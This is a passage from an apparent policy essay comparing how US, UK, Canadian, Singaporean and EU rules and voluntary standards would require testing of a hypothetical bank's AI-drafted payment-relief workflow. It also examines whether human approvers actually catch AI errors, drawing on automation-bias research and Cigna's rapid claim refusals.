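That article criticizes the agencies for removing a framework without replacing it. Under SR 11-7, a model had a named owner, an independent validator, performance thresholds and monitoring. In a chain of agents, each agent's output becomes the next one's input, so a mistake can pass through many agents before anyone notices. The article asks whether a bank could name the person accountable for each agent in its critical processes, "not the committee, not the function, the human".

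Some politicians also want more supervision. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the agencies. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee cited risks from AI in urging regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks.

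Defenders of the exclusion respond that it leaves no gap, because banks must manage all their risks whether or not a particular guidance document covers them. Sullivan & Cromwell take this view of the footnote. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, likewise writes that banks are still obliged to confront the risks of AI. Supervisors had begun asking about AI in routine bank examinations by June, according to a Reuters story summarised in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have some of the tools they need.

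Both sides agree that the bank remains responsible, but they disagree about whether that is enough when the guidance gives no method for meeting the responsibility. The operations team at the invented bank cannot tell from a general duty to manage risk that its letter-writing tool needs validation, and risk staff cannot tell from it what a good validation would look like. An examiner can ask about AI, but the bank can answer only for the workflows it knows about. Including AI in SR 26-2 would not have solved this last problem, because guidance on testing does not help a bank find workflows that nobody has reported.

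The pace of change is a good reason not to prescribe particular tests for agents, but a weaker reason to leave agents out of general principles. A requirement to name an owner, or to have someone other than the builder test the tool, will not go out of date when a vendor releases a new model. SR 26-2 consists largely of such principles and disclaims any enforcement, so including AI would have formally committed banks to very little.

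The agencies could reply that banks felt bound by SR 11-7 even though it was also non-binding. The American Banker article notes that the Government Accountability Office, which investigates and audits for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, whatever the agencies called it. Many banks might have treated a few general sentences about AI as binding too. This concern is serious, but the agencies could have addressed part of it by stating that they were still consulting on the details and that the principles were a starting point for AI.

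In the April bulletin, the OCC wrote that the agencies would issue a request for information (a public call for comments) "in the near future" on model risk management, and in particular on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. The OCC repeated the plan in its spring report, and Goodwin took the plan as a sign that formal guidance was coming. By early December 2026, more than seven months after the bulletin, there was no sign that the agencies had issued the request. The only further step came in November, when the OCC (2026) gave its own examiners a framework for generative and agentic AI.

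## Which other rules and standards apply?

SR 26-2 leaves each bank to choose its own controls for generative and agentic AI. Several other rules cover these systems, but each applies only to certain organisations or uses. The payment-relief workflow would therefore have to meet different requirements in London, Toronto, Frankfurt and New York, even if the borrower's letter and the language model were the same.

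### The OCC's framework for bank examiners

The closest US counterpart to model risk guidance for AI agents is a framework that the OCC wrote for its own examiners. The OCC published it on 4 November 2026 with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026). Since the autumn, the US administration has officially called all artificial intelligence "super intelligence", or SI, regardless of its level of ability. The OCC explains in a footnote that the April guidance already applies to other kinds of AI, so the framework is more relevant to generative and agentic systems.

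The framework has sixteen components in six groups, which the OCC calls pillars. The right-hand column below applies each pillar to the invented bank.

| Pillar | What an examiner considers | A question about the payment-relief workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | May it refuse relief, or only word a refusal that someone else has decided on? |
| Risk | What happens if an output or action is unfit for its purpose | How many borrowers might default after a wrong refusal? |
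| Control | What prevents wrong, unauthorised or unsafe actions | Can the workflow's login do more than record a payment pause? |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable for it | Does anyone except the clerk ever look at the refusals? |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can contain a failure and carry on | Could staff answer 80 letters by hand tomorrow? |
| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls still work | Has anyone tested it since the last change to the prompt? |

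The OCC suggests that a bank rank its uses of AI by their potential consequences, the transfer of agency (roughly, how far the software acts in people's place) and the degree of human oversight, and give less weight to technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting.

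The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists the factors that a bank may weigh under the new framework, including the impact on customers and whether anyone can reverse the decision. These factors suit the payment-relief workflow better than the measure of materiality in SR 26-2, which can miss harm to borrowers.

The drafting example could also mislead a bank, because the operations team would probably describe its workflow as internal drafting assistance. An examiner would have to find out what the clerk does with the drafts. The OCC distinguishes between a human in the loop, who reviews and approves an output before anyone uses it, and a human on the loop, who monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. The clerk is formally in the loop, but if the clerk approves every draft without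 reading it, the bank has neither kind of oversight.

The framework ends with illustrative definitions of risk tiers and an illustrative method for sorting AI uses into them. A bank doesn't have to adopt either. The general principle is that uses with greater consequences may justify tighter limits on autonomy, more direct human oversight and more independent validation. The payment-relief workflow would rank high on consequences, and also on transfer of agency once the team stopped correcting the drafts.

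Many of the components describe practices that could have closed the accountability gap at the invented bank. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, a bank may write down before deployment, and again after a material change, what a system is for, what it is not for, which data it can use and when a person must review its work. The bank may also keep a complete inventory, name an owner for each use and require approval at set points. It may monitor for rare events that do serious harm as well as for average performance, which would matter for an error like Wells Fargo's, which affected about two borrowers a week.

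The OCC says the framework creates no expectations for banks. Banks don't have to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Under a federal regulation on supervisory guidance, the OCC tells its examiners not to criticise a bank formally for failing to comply with guidance, although they may use guidance to illustrate sound practice. As with SR 26-2, an examiner would need to show that the bank had acted unsafely or broken a law.

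The framework could still influence banks. Morrison Foerster notes that it shows what examiners may consider, and a bank that expects to be asked for an inventory of its AI uses has a reason to prepare one. But examiners adjust their work to how material a use is, so they are more likely to start with a large system that the bank has told them about than with a letter-writing tool in the operations department.

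The OCC also tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. A wrong refusal is already a credit, compliance or operational problem, and a separate AI category might let the operations team assume that another department was responsible for it. But the work can also be divided among too many departments. American Banker says records management, procurement, legal, internal audit, risk and compliance must all revise their assumptions for AI that acts unprompted. Each of the six could do its part properly without anyone checking whether the workflow refuses the right borrowers.

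The OCC discloses that it used AI to help prepare the framework and that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content. The invented bank would describe its refusal letters in much the same way.

### The UK's SS1/23

British supervisors ask for much more, but from fewer banks. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the financial soundness of banks, set out its expectations in *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), known as SS1/23. The document has applied since 17 May 2024.

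The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) defines a model as a quantitative method, system or approach that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input into output. Unlike the US definition, it allows the output to be "quantitative or qualitative". On its web page for *SS1/23* (2023), the PRA adds that the statement's principles apply to any model that informs business decisions, regardless of technology and whether the model was developed in-house or bought from a vendor.

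The payment-relief workflow probably counts as a model, because a language model is a statistical system and a letter refusing relief is a qualitative output. A bank could argue that it doesn't, because the PRA describes model outputs in the background section as estimates, forecasts, predictions or projections, and a refusal does not appear to be any of these.

That argument would not free the bank from testing, because the PRA also has expectations for tools that don't count as models. The PRA considers it good practice to test any quantitative method that supports business decisions, including end-user computing tools, for correct implementation and use. Banks should also consider applying the relevant parts of model risk management to complex decision rules that have a material effect on the business. It would be odd to apply these expectations to a fixed set of rules but not to a language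 model, whose results are harder to predict.

If the workflow is a model, the invented bank must record it in an inventory, name a model owner who is accountable for its development, use and performance, and have someone independent review its inputs, calculations and outputs. Its operations team did none of this. The validators must not take part in development or have a stake in the model's approval. The PRA also expects them to have a separate reporting line from the developers and owners, whereas SR 26-2 puts less emphasis on organisational structure.

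The bank must also make a senior manager responsible for model risk management as a whole. This must be the most senior person responsible for the risks from the bank's models, and their formal statement of responsibilities must include the duty. The PRA adds that the appointment does not relieve owners, developers and users of their own duties. In the invented bank, the complaints officer could then start with the workflow's owner, who should know what it is for, and the senior manager, who should know why nobody had validated it.

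The PRA wants banks to compare each model's intended use with its actual use in the inventory. If the operations team had registered its tool as one that "helps draft letters", that comparison would have shown that nobody was correcting the drafts any more.

The amount of validation depends on the model's tier, which combines materiality and complexity. Materiality can include the number of customers affected, so the bank would have to count its 20,000 requests a year as well as the value of the loans. The other factors concern the model's importance to business decisions and its potential effect on the firm's solvency and financial performance. They don't include harm to an individual borrower, so the workflow could still end up in a low tier and get a light review.

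Complexity would raise the rating. The PRA expects models to carry more risk when their output is hard to anticipate, their results are hard to reproduce or their data is unstructured. A workflow that reads free-form letters and may give different answers to the same letter has all three features.

The PRA also expects banks to test material changes by comparing outputs from before and after the change with actual outcomes. Suppose the vendor replaces the language model, and the invented bank runs 500 old letters through both versions. The old version gets 20 letters wrong and the new one gets 15 wrong. If the old version got ten of those 15 right, the update has removed 15 errors but introduced ten new ones. The bank would want to read those ten letters before switching.

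For vendors' models, the bank should make sure that the vendor validated the model to the bank's own standards, and then validate its own use of the product. The operations team can validate the bank's use, but confirming the vendor's validation is difficult with a general-purpose language model, because the vendor did not build it to decide on payment relief and has no reason to have tested it for that.

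Under the PRA's SS1/23, a bank can grant temporary exceptions to validation, and periodic revalidation can be less detailed than the first review. SS1/23 also includes analysis of overrides among the monitoring tests, as SR 11-7 did in the US until 2026.

The statement's main weakness is its scope. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) applies SS1/23 only to firms with permission to use internal models to calculate how much capital they must hold. *PS6/23* (2023) explains that the PRA adopted this limit after consultation. Other UK banks are welcome to use the principles but don't have to, and the statement excludes credit unions, insurers and UK branches of foreign banks.

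A small lender without permission to use internal capital models does not come under SS1/23, but it could use the same language model and prompt as a bank with that permission, and refuse the same borrowers. It would still have to follow the rules of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) gives examples of good and poor practice from its supervision and its AI testing schemes.

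Even for the banks it covers, SS1/23 sets supervisory expectations, not legal rules. Banks must update a self-assessment at least once a year and be able to show it to the PRA on request, though they don't routinely submit it. This is still firmer than US policy, since the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves.

### Canada and Singapore

Canada's financial supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), published its final Guideline E-23 in September 2025. The guideline takes effect on 1 May 2027 and applies to all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers. It covers banks regardless of their size or how they calculate capital, though these factors may affect how much a bank has to do.

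OSFI's definition of a model names AI and machine learning and refers to results in general, not just numerical estimates. The payment-relief workflow therefore fits this definition more easily than the British one. A Canadian bank would have to list the workflow in its inventory if the risk was more than negligible, rate that risk, and have someone independent of the developers review the workflow. The bank may consider customer impact and the model's autonomy, among other factors, when rating the risk, so it would have an explicit basis for rating a small relief programme as high-risk.

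As in Britain, these are supervisory expectations, which OSFI can enforce through its ordinary powers over banks. A workflow that a Canadian bank's staff built in 2026 could refuse relief for months before the new guideline took effect.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) published draft guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025. They would apply to all financial institutions, and they mention generative AI and agents. Under the draft, firms should identify where they use AI, keep an inventory, and judge each use by its impact, its complexity and the firm's reliance on it. Testing and review before deployment depend on that judgement, and the riskiest uses get the most independent review. MAS proposed giving firms twelve months to adapt after issuing the final text.

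Reliance is a helpful criterion for a workflow that grows gradually. At the invented bank, reliance rose sharply even if the model and prompt stayed the same, so tracking it would have given the bank a reason to test again.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies well beyond banking. Its strictest duties for permitted systems concern "high-risk" uses, which include assessing people's creditworthiness, selecting job applicants, and deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits.

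The Act gives most of the testing duties to a system's provider rather than its deployer, the organisation that uses it. An organisation that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name for its own use is also a provider. The bank would therefore be both provider and deployer if its operations team built a high-risk workflow. The vendor has separate duties for its general-purpose model, and fulfilling them would not relieve the bank of its own.

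It is hard to say whether payment relief is a high-risk use. The Act covers systems intended to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons, with an exception for detecting fraud, but doesn't mention relief for existing borrowers. If the model is prompted to judge whether a borrower will manage to resume payments, the workflow assesses ability to repay, which is close to the ordinary meaning of creditworthiness. If the model is only prompted to check whether the borrower has lost a job and has made no other request in the past year, the bank could argue that the workflow checks eligibility, not creditworthiness. A colleague could turn that eligibility check into an assessment of ability to repay by adding one sentence to the prompt.

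The bank might also rely on an exemption for systems that perform a narrow procedural or preparatory task and do not materially influence the decision. A tool that sorted letters by language would probably qualify, but one that writes "we are unable to grant" for a clerk to approve almost certainly would not. The exemption also excludes systems that profile people, and profiling includes automatically evaluating a person's economic situation from personal data. The payment-relief workflow looks up the borrower's account for roughly that purpose.

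If the workflow is high-risk, the bank must test it before putting it into service, using metrics and thresholds it chose in advance. The employee who tried a dozen old letters and liked the replies had no threshold, so no result could have counted as a failure. The bank must also manage the risks, keep technical documentation, make sure the system records events, and design it so people can oversee it.

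However, the EU law does not require the tester to be independent, so on this point it is less strict than a British supervisory statement, even though it is backed by fines. For creditworthiness systems, the provider carries out the required conformity assessment without an outside body. The people who wrote the prompt could therefore also run the tests, unless the bank's own rules forbade it.

As deployer, the bank must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before it first uses a creditworthiness system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The borrower in the earlier example was refused in March and complained in September, so if the bank kept the log for only six months, it might be gone when the complaints officer needed it. Banking law may require the bank to keep it longer.

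Under the Act's original timetable, these high-risk duties applied from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as assessing creditworthiness. If the postponement was adopted, an EU bank has about another year to prepare; otherwise, the duties already apply.

The testing duty in the EU's 2024 regulation on financial firms' IT systems already covers staff-built tools. It may be the most direct rule anywhere for a workflow built by an operations team. But the duty concerns the reliability and security of IT, so a bank could confirm that the workflow retrieves the right account and sends each letter to the right address without learning how often the letter contains the wrong decision.

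### US federal agencies

US federal agencies have firmer testing requirements for AI than US banks do. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. The term covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. It can apply whether or not a human oversees the decision, so a clerk's approval would not exempt a workflow.

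An agency must test high-impact AI before deployment, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train the people who operate it, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the impact assessment, and an official must accept the remaining risk. Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to put these practices in place, and were supposed to stop using high-impact AI that did not comply.

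OMB presumes that AI used to decide on government loans and benefits is high-impact, so the payment-relief workflow would almost certainly qualify if a federal lending programme built it for its own borrowers. A national bank could run the same workflow without any equivalent duty to test it.

The memorandum lets an agency's chief AI officer waive a minimum practice for a particular use by explaining in writing that the practice would increase overall risks to rights or safety or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must report the waiver to OMB, review it regularly and publish a summary. Pilots can also go ahead without the minimum practices if they are limited in time and scale and the chief AI officer approves them.

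"Unacceptable impediment" could be abused in the same way as the "urgent business need" in SR 26-2. But a named official has to grant the waiver in writing for a specific use. OMB can ask that official for reasons, which makes it a forum in Bovens's terms. A bank manager who skips validation under SR 26-2 may never have to explain why to anyone outside the bank.

The humanities grants show that such a memorandum can do little by itself. OMB issued M-25-21 on 3 April 2025, two days after the NEH's acting chairman told Fox that the decision was his. An earlier memorandum, from 2024, set minimum practices for AI that affected people's rights, and it was still in place when Fox put the grants through ChatGPT. Whether it covered humanities grants is arguable, but it did not lead anyone to test the prompt before the cancellation letters went out.

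### Voluntary standards

Organisations outside these regimes can adopt a voluntary standard. The best-known American one is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. It groups the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST recommends testing a system under conditions like those in which people will use it, and involving assessors who did not build it. Charities and banks alike can use the framework, but it doesn't specify how well a system must perform.

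NIST has also started work on standards for AI agents, focusing on security, identity and how agents connect to other systems. Such standards might have helped PocketOS, whose agent held a token that could delete live data. They would be less help to a borrower whose letter the model misinterpreted, because a workflow with a secure identity can still misapply the relief policy.

Organisations can be certified against ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for AI management systems. An outside auditor checks whether the organisation has a working system, with policies, assigned roles, risk assessments and a process for improvement. The certificate covers that management system within a stated scope, not any particular workflow.

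A certified bank could therefore have a payment-relief workflow that refuses the wrong people. The auditor might sample some workflows, but would mainly check whether the bank follows its own procedures. A vendor's certificate is even weaker evidence of how the workflow treats borrowers, because the vendor's auditor has never seen the operations team's prompt. Certification is still useful if it makes a bank build an inventory and assign owners, because the complaints officer lacked both.

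### The rules and standards compared

| Instrument | Covers tools built in-house? | Covers agents? | Test before use? | Independent tester? | Named person? | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCC examiner framework | Yes | Yes | Suggested, depending on risk | Suggested, depending on risk | Suggested | No |
| SS1/23 (UK) | Yes | Yes, if they count as models | Yes, with temporary exceptions | Yes | Model owner and senior manager | Supervisory expectation for banks with approved capital models |
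| Guideline E-23 (Canada) | Yes | Yes, if they count as models | Yes, in proportion to risk | Yes, in proportion to risk | Model owner | Supervisory expectation from 1 May 2027 |
| MAS guidelines (Singapore), 2025 draft | Yes | Yes, explicitly | Yes, in proportion to risk | For higher-risk uses | Board and senior management are responsible | Supervisory expectation, a year after final issue |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Yes | Yes, without naming them | Yes | No, for most uses | People assigned to oversight, but no single owner | Law, from August 2026 or, if postponed, December 2027 |
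| M-25-21, high-impact uses | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless waived or a pilot | An independent reviewer in the agency | Official who accepts the risk | On federal agencies |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Yes | Yes | Recommended | Recommended | Recommends clear roles | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Yes, within the certified scope | Yes, within the certified scope | The organisation sets its own tests | An outside auditor, but for the management system | Requires assigned roles | No, unless a contract requires it |

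Every instrument in the table covers tools that an organisation's own staff have built. A bank's workflow isn't exempt from SS1/23 or the EU AI Act just because it was never a product. The instruments differ more in who must comply and whether the people who built a tool may also approve it.

### Where someone would have to test the payment-relief workflow

A large British bank with approved capital models would have to have the workflow validated by people who did not build it. From May 2027, a Canadian bank of any size would need a review of the workflow unless the bank could show that the risk was negligible. Singapore's draft guidelines would require a bank to test the workflow, and how independent the review had to be would depend on how the bank rated the risk.

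An EU bank already has to test the workflow as an IT system. If the workflow assesses creditworthiness, the AI Act would also require a test of how well it makes decisions, which the operations team could run itself. Whether the workflow assesses creditworthiness depends partly on the wording of the prompt. A US federal agency would have to test the workflow before using it on borrowers, unless a named official approved a waiver or a pilot.

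No instrument in the table specifically requires a US national bank to test the workflow. The bank must operate safely and obey lending law, and an examiner may ask about the workflow, but the bank chooses the test and who performs it. A small British lender outside SS1/23 also has no specific PRA duty to validate the workflow. An American charity that used the same workflow to award hardship grants would not have an examiner.

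## Does a human approver catch the errors?

Organisations that deploy a workflow without validating it usually rely on a person to approve its output. In the hypothetical bank, that person is the clerk, and nobody has measured how many wrong drafts the clerk catches.

Suppose the workflow drafts 20,000 decisions a year and gets 4% of them, or 800, wrong. If clerks catch 60% of these errors, 320 wrong decisions still go out, more than one per working day on average. In general, *N* drafts with error rate *e* and catch rate *c* leave *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*) wrong decisions.

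| Share of wrong drafts that clerks catch | Wrong decisions sent if 4% of drafts are wrong | Wrong decisions sent if 2% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 800 | 400 |
| 20% | 640 | 320 |
| 40% | 480 | 240 |
| 60% | 320 | 160 |
| 80% | 160 | 80 |
| 95% | 40 | 20 |

Both rates are assumptions. The 60% is the average share of errors that people found in Panko's spreadsheet inspection experiments. It isn't a pessimistic figure for a clerk who has to get 80 letters out, because the people in the experiments knew that their task was to find errors.

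The table also omits the errors a clerk introduces by changing correct drafts. If 4% of the 20,000 drafts are wrong, 800 are wrong and 19,200 are right. A clerk who catches 60% of the wrong drafts misses 320, and if the clerk also wrongly changes 2% of the right ones, that adds 384 new errors. The total is then 704, not much below the 800 there would be with no clerk.

The catch rate can also fall when the error rate falls. Suppose the team improves the prompt and halves the error rate, but the clerk sees fewer mistakes, checks less carefully, and catches 20% of them instead of 60%. The bank still sends 320 wrong decisions a year.

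### Why attention falls when the system is usually right

*Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, described this problem in industrial control rooms and aircraft. Designers automate a process because they think people are unreliable, then ask a person to watch it and take over when the automation fails. People are bad at watching for rare events. Even a motivated person cannot pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Operators also lose skills they no longer practise, and they need those skills most when the automation fails.

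Hsu and colleagues cite Bainbridge, along with later research on automation and on drivers who must take back control of a car. They conclude that a person who supervises a competent system tends to become slow and disengaged, and to approve the system's output by reflex. Researchers call the tendency to accept output without enough scrutiny automation bias.

At a 4% error rate, about three of the 80 drafts the clerk reviews each day are wrong, and they are as well written as the correct ones. The clerks who used to decide these requests by hand will gradually forget the exceptions in the relief policy, and a new clerk may never learn them.

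The bank built the workflow to save time, which makes this worse. If it takes five minutes to read a letter, open the account and check the policy, 80 drafts take six hours and forty minutes. A clerk who properly checks each draft has almost no time for anything else, and a manager may regard the checking as waste.

### Experiments with reviewers

In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with the help of AI recommendations. Some recommendations came from a system that discriminated, and others from one the researchers had programmed to be fair.

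Gaudeul and colleagues report that participants followed the AI's advice in 55% of cases, whether or not the AI was biased. They often rejected the advice, but no more often when it was biased, so their review did not prevent the discrimination. Switching to the fair system reduced gender bias in the decisions, but not bias by nationality. The EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission unit that published the study, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

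Discrimination is particularly hard for a reviewer to catch because it is a pattern across many cases and may be invisible in any one of them. But if the payment-relief workflow overlooks a sentence about a lost job, the clerk can find that sentence by reading the letter. The study therefore gives more reason to doubt that the clerk will catch bias than to doubt that the clerk will catch a misread letter.

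*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports more encouraging results from two samples, one from the US Military Academy at West Point and one from the general public. Participants made an identification, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. In both samples, they switched to a wrong recommendation less than 10% of the time. Unlike the clerk, they gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, which may have helped, although the experiment did not set out to test this. It also measured only how often people follow wrong advice, not how often they miss something the AI has left out, such as an exception in the relief policy.

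*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that much of the reported automation bias may come from participants who had no incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly. It counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that found no bias all used experts on tasks that suited their work.

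The professionals in the Commission's study did not screen out the biased advice, even though that reasoning implies that an experienced clerk should do better than an online worker. A clerk may also have an incentive to send letters quickly rather than look for errors if the bank tracks only the number of letters sent.

Reviewers did better with a different kind of AI assistance in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026). A court can give a default judgment when the person being sued does not respond, but someone should first check that the claim meets the legal requirements. In a debt case, for example, the papers should show that the debtor agreed to the debt and that the suing company now owns it. Reviewers who used an AI assistant with citations were 6.0% more accurate on average, and spent over 25% less time on each requirement, than reviewers without it.

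These reviewers were checking legal papers, not an AI's decisions, so the result doesn't measure how often a human approver catches an AI's errors. But it suggests a better design for the clerk's screen. The assistant helped people answer narrow questions and cited evidence they could check. The payment-relief workflow presents a finished letter and leaves the clerk to work out which questions to ask. It could instead list each condition in the relief policy beside the relevant sentence from the borrower's letter and the relevant line from the account.

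Explaining how the software works may help less. In The Parliament Magazine, researchers report an experiment in which people who were told how an algorithm worked still did not learn to disregard its poor advice. The same article mentions child welfare experts who did correct an algorithm's wrong advice. They probably knew things about the families that the algorithm did not, whereas the clerk may know only what the workflow displays.

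The invented bank could not adopt a catch rate from any of these experiments. Even in hiring, where AI is common, Kaya and Bogers (2026) write that studies comparing the fairness of human, AI and combined decisions remain scarce.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim

The US health insurer Cigna is a well-documented example of rapid approval, although its software was much simpler than a language model. Its PxDx system checked whether the patient's diagnosis was one for which Cigna considered the test or treatment necessary. If it wasn't, the claim went to a company doctor, whose signature made the refusal official.

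In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, citing internal company documents, that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 payment requests this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor refused 121,000 of them. Former employees said that doctors signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor said that a batch of 50 took only 10 seconds.

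Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them. In a later statement, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as software that matches codes, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". It said that the process covered about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that refusals made up less than 1% of its claims, and that the review took place after treatment, so nobody was denied care. The statement does not address the 1.2-second figure.

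Quick approval can reasonably be defended if the rule behind it is sound. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who helped create the system, told ProPublica that reviewing each refusal by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and would require many more doctors. For a $350 blood test, a full review might cost more than the test. But a signature after 1.2 seconds adds no protection for the patient beyond the rule itself, so Cigna would need to test the rule.

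More time would not always have helped either. One patient appealed after Cigna refused to pay for a vitamin D test that had confirmed a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor reviewed the case and upheld the refusal because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside doctor overturned the refusal seven months after the test. Cigna estimated in an internal document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal, so the company would learn of few of its mistakes.

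Management also influences how long reviewers take. A later ProPublica report (reposted by PNHP, a doctors' advocacy group) describes Cigna dashboards from early 2022 that showed a handling time of four minutes for requests to approve treatment in advance. Some medical directors objected that they could not review the cases properly in that time.

### How to measure approval

The invented bank can start by checking its log for how long clerks take to approve drafts. A 300-word hardship letter takes more than a minute to read at an ordinary speed, so a clerk who approves a draft after ten seconds has not read the letter. The bank should look at the whole distribution of times, because a few half-hour cases can raise the average while the clerk approves the rest on sight. A long time is little evidence that the clerk read the letter, since the clerk may have left the draft open while away from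 the desk.

Edits and rejections are more informative, provided that the bank counts only those that change the decision. Their number also sets an upper limit on the catch rate. If independent testing shows that 4% of drafts are wrong, and clerks change the decision in 0.1% of all drafts, they can have caught at most 20 of the 800 wrong drafts, or 2.5%. To catch 60% of the wrong drafts, they would have to change the decision in at least 2.4% of all drafts, or about two a day.

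The clerks' approval rate, whether high or low, doesn't prove whether they are catching errors. The Commission's experiment showed this for high rejection rates. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, uses participants' agreement with the AI to measure automation bias, but also reports their accuracy. To measure the clerks' accuracy, the bank also needs to know which drafts were wrong.

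The bank can learn that by planting errors. Someone outside the operations team takes a real letter from a borrower who qualifies for relief, writes a refusal in the workflow's usual style and puts it in the clerk's queue. If the clerk approves it, the software records the approval and stops the draft before it changes the loan record or reaches the borrower. A colleague then promptly gives the borrower a correct answer. The bank has to test the interception first, because if it failed, the bank would send out a decision it had deliberately made wrong.

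The planted errors should resemble those the workflow makes. A refusal that cites last year's policy is harder to spot than a letter addressed to the wrong person, so it makes sense to record the catch rate for each kind of error separately. Planted errors should also be rare. Ten a day would make mistakes four times as common as usual, which might make the clerk more alert and the approval step look better than it is.

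Planting one wrong draft a week, or about 50 a year, would hardly change the clerk's day. If the clerk caught 30 of the 50, the estimated catch rate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 46% to 74%. With 800 wrong drafts a year, that range would mean about 210 to 430 wrong decisions. The estimate is rough, but if the clerk caught only five of the 50, the approval step would clearly be failing.

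Planted errors test only for mistakes that someone thought of. A blind second decision on a random sample of approved cases can reveal others.

Clerks may see planted errors as a trap, with some justification if the bank uses the results to punish them. A low catch rate may be due more to the number of drafts or the design of the screen than to the clerk. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, says in draft guidance from June 2026 that meaningful oversight requires enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. It suggests using performance measures that reward the quality of oversight decisions and investigating reviewers who consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changes.

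### Classing a workflow by how people use it

Measurements make little difference if the bank can keep calling the workflow "human-approved" regardless of the results. Hsu and colleagues would prevent this by using approval logs, rather than settings, to determine a deployment's level of autonomy. Their five tiers of autonomy range from T0, where the software can only read or suggest, to T4, where it acts within fixed limits without anyone approving its actions at the time.

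The payment-relief workflow's settings put it in T2, where the software carries out a multi-step task but a person approves every material action and can see exactly which record or resource the action will affect. If people approved actions reflexively, the workflow would move to T3, where the software handles the whole task and asks a person for help when it is uncertain or meets a predefined hazard.

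Reclassifying the workflow would also expose a gap in the invented bank's design. A T3 workflow is supposed to refer difficult cases to a person, but this one sends the clerk an equally confident draft for every borrower. The bank would have to make sure the clerk actually checks each draft before approving it again, or build in triggers that stop the workflow and refer the case to a person, for instance when a letter mentions a serious illness.

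Hsu and colleagues do not say how fast or uniform approvals must be to count as reflexive, so a bank that assesses its own logs could choose a lenient threshold. A clerk who knows about the rule could also get around it by waiting thirty seconds and changing a word. Planted errors are harder to game, but the draft says only that they "may be important to consider".

Hsu and colleagues also point out that a T4 system with well-tested limits may be safer than a T3 system whose human fallback is unreliable. Their example of T4 is card fraud detection, where software approves or declines a payment within milliseconds under preset rules. No one is expected to check each payment, so the bank has to put its effort into the limits.

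### Should a person stay in each decision?

*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that officials at the Bank of England and the FSB regard human oversight of individual outputs as an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI. In May 2026, they suggested that it is more important to retain overall accountability. Firms should make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process, as they would have done before they used AI.

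In the invented bank, this would shift attention from the clerk to the head of operations. The clerk sees one letter at a time and cannot tell that the workflow refuses too many people who have lost their jobs. A manager who answers for the results of the whole relief programme has a reason to find out and can pay for testing. The approval step can make the manager less likely to check, because it lets them assume that the clerk is catching the errors. It may also leave the clerk to take the blame.

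Financial firms have similar doubts about individual approval. At Bank of England roundtables with banks and insurers in late 2025, several participants wanted risk management to put more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what AI systems can do (Bank of England, 2026). Members of the Bank's AI consortium said that keeping a human in the loop may become harder as agents move from the back office to market-facing work (Bank of England, *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). Firms have a financial interest in this conclusion because they pay the approvers' salaries.

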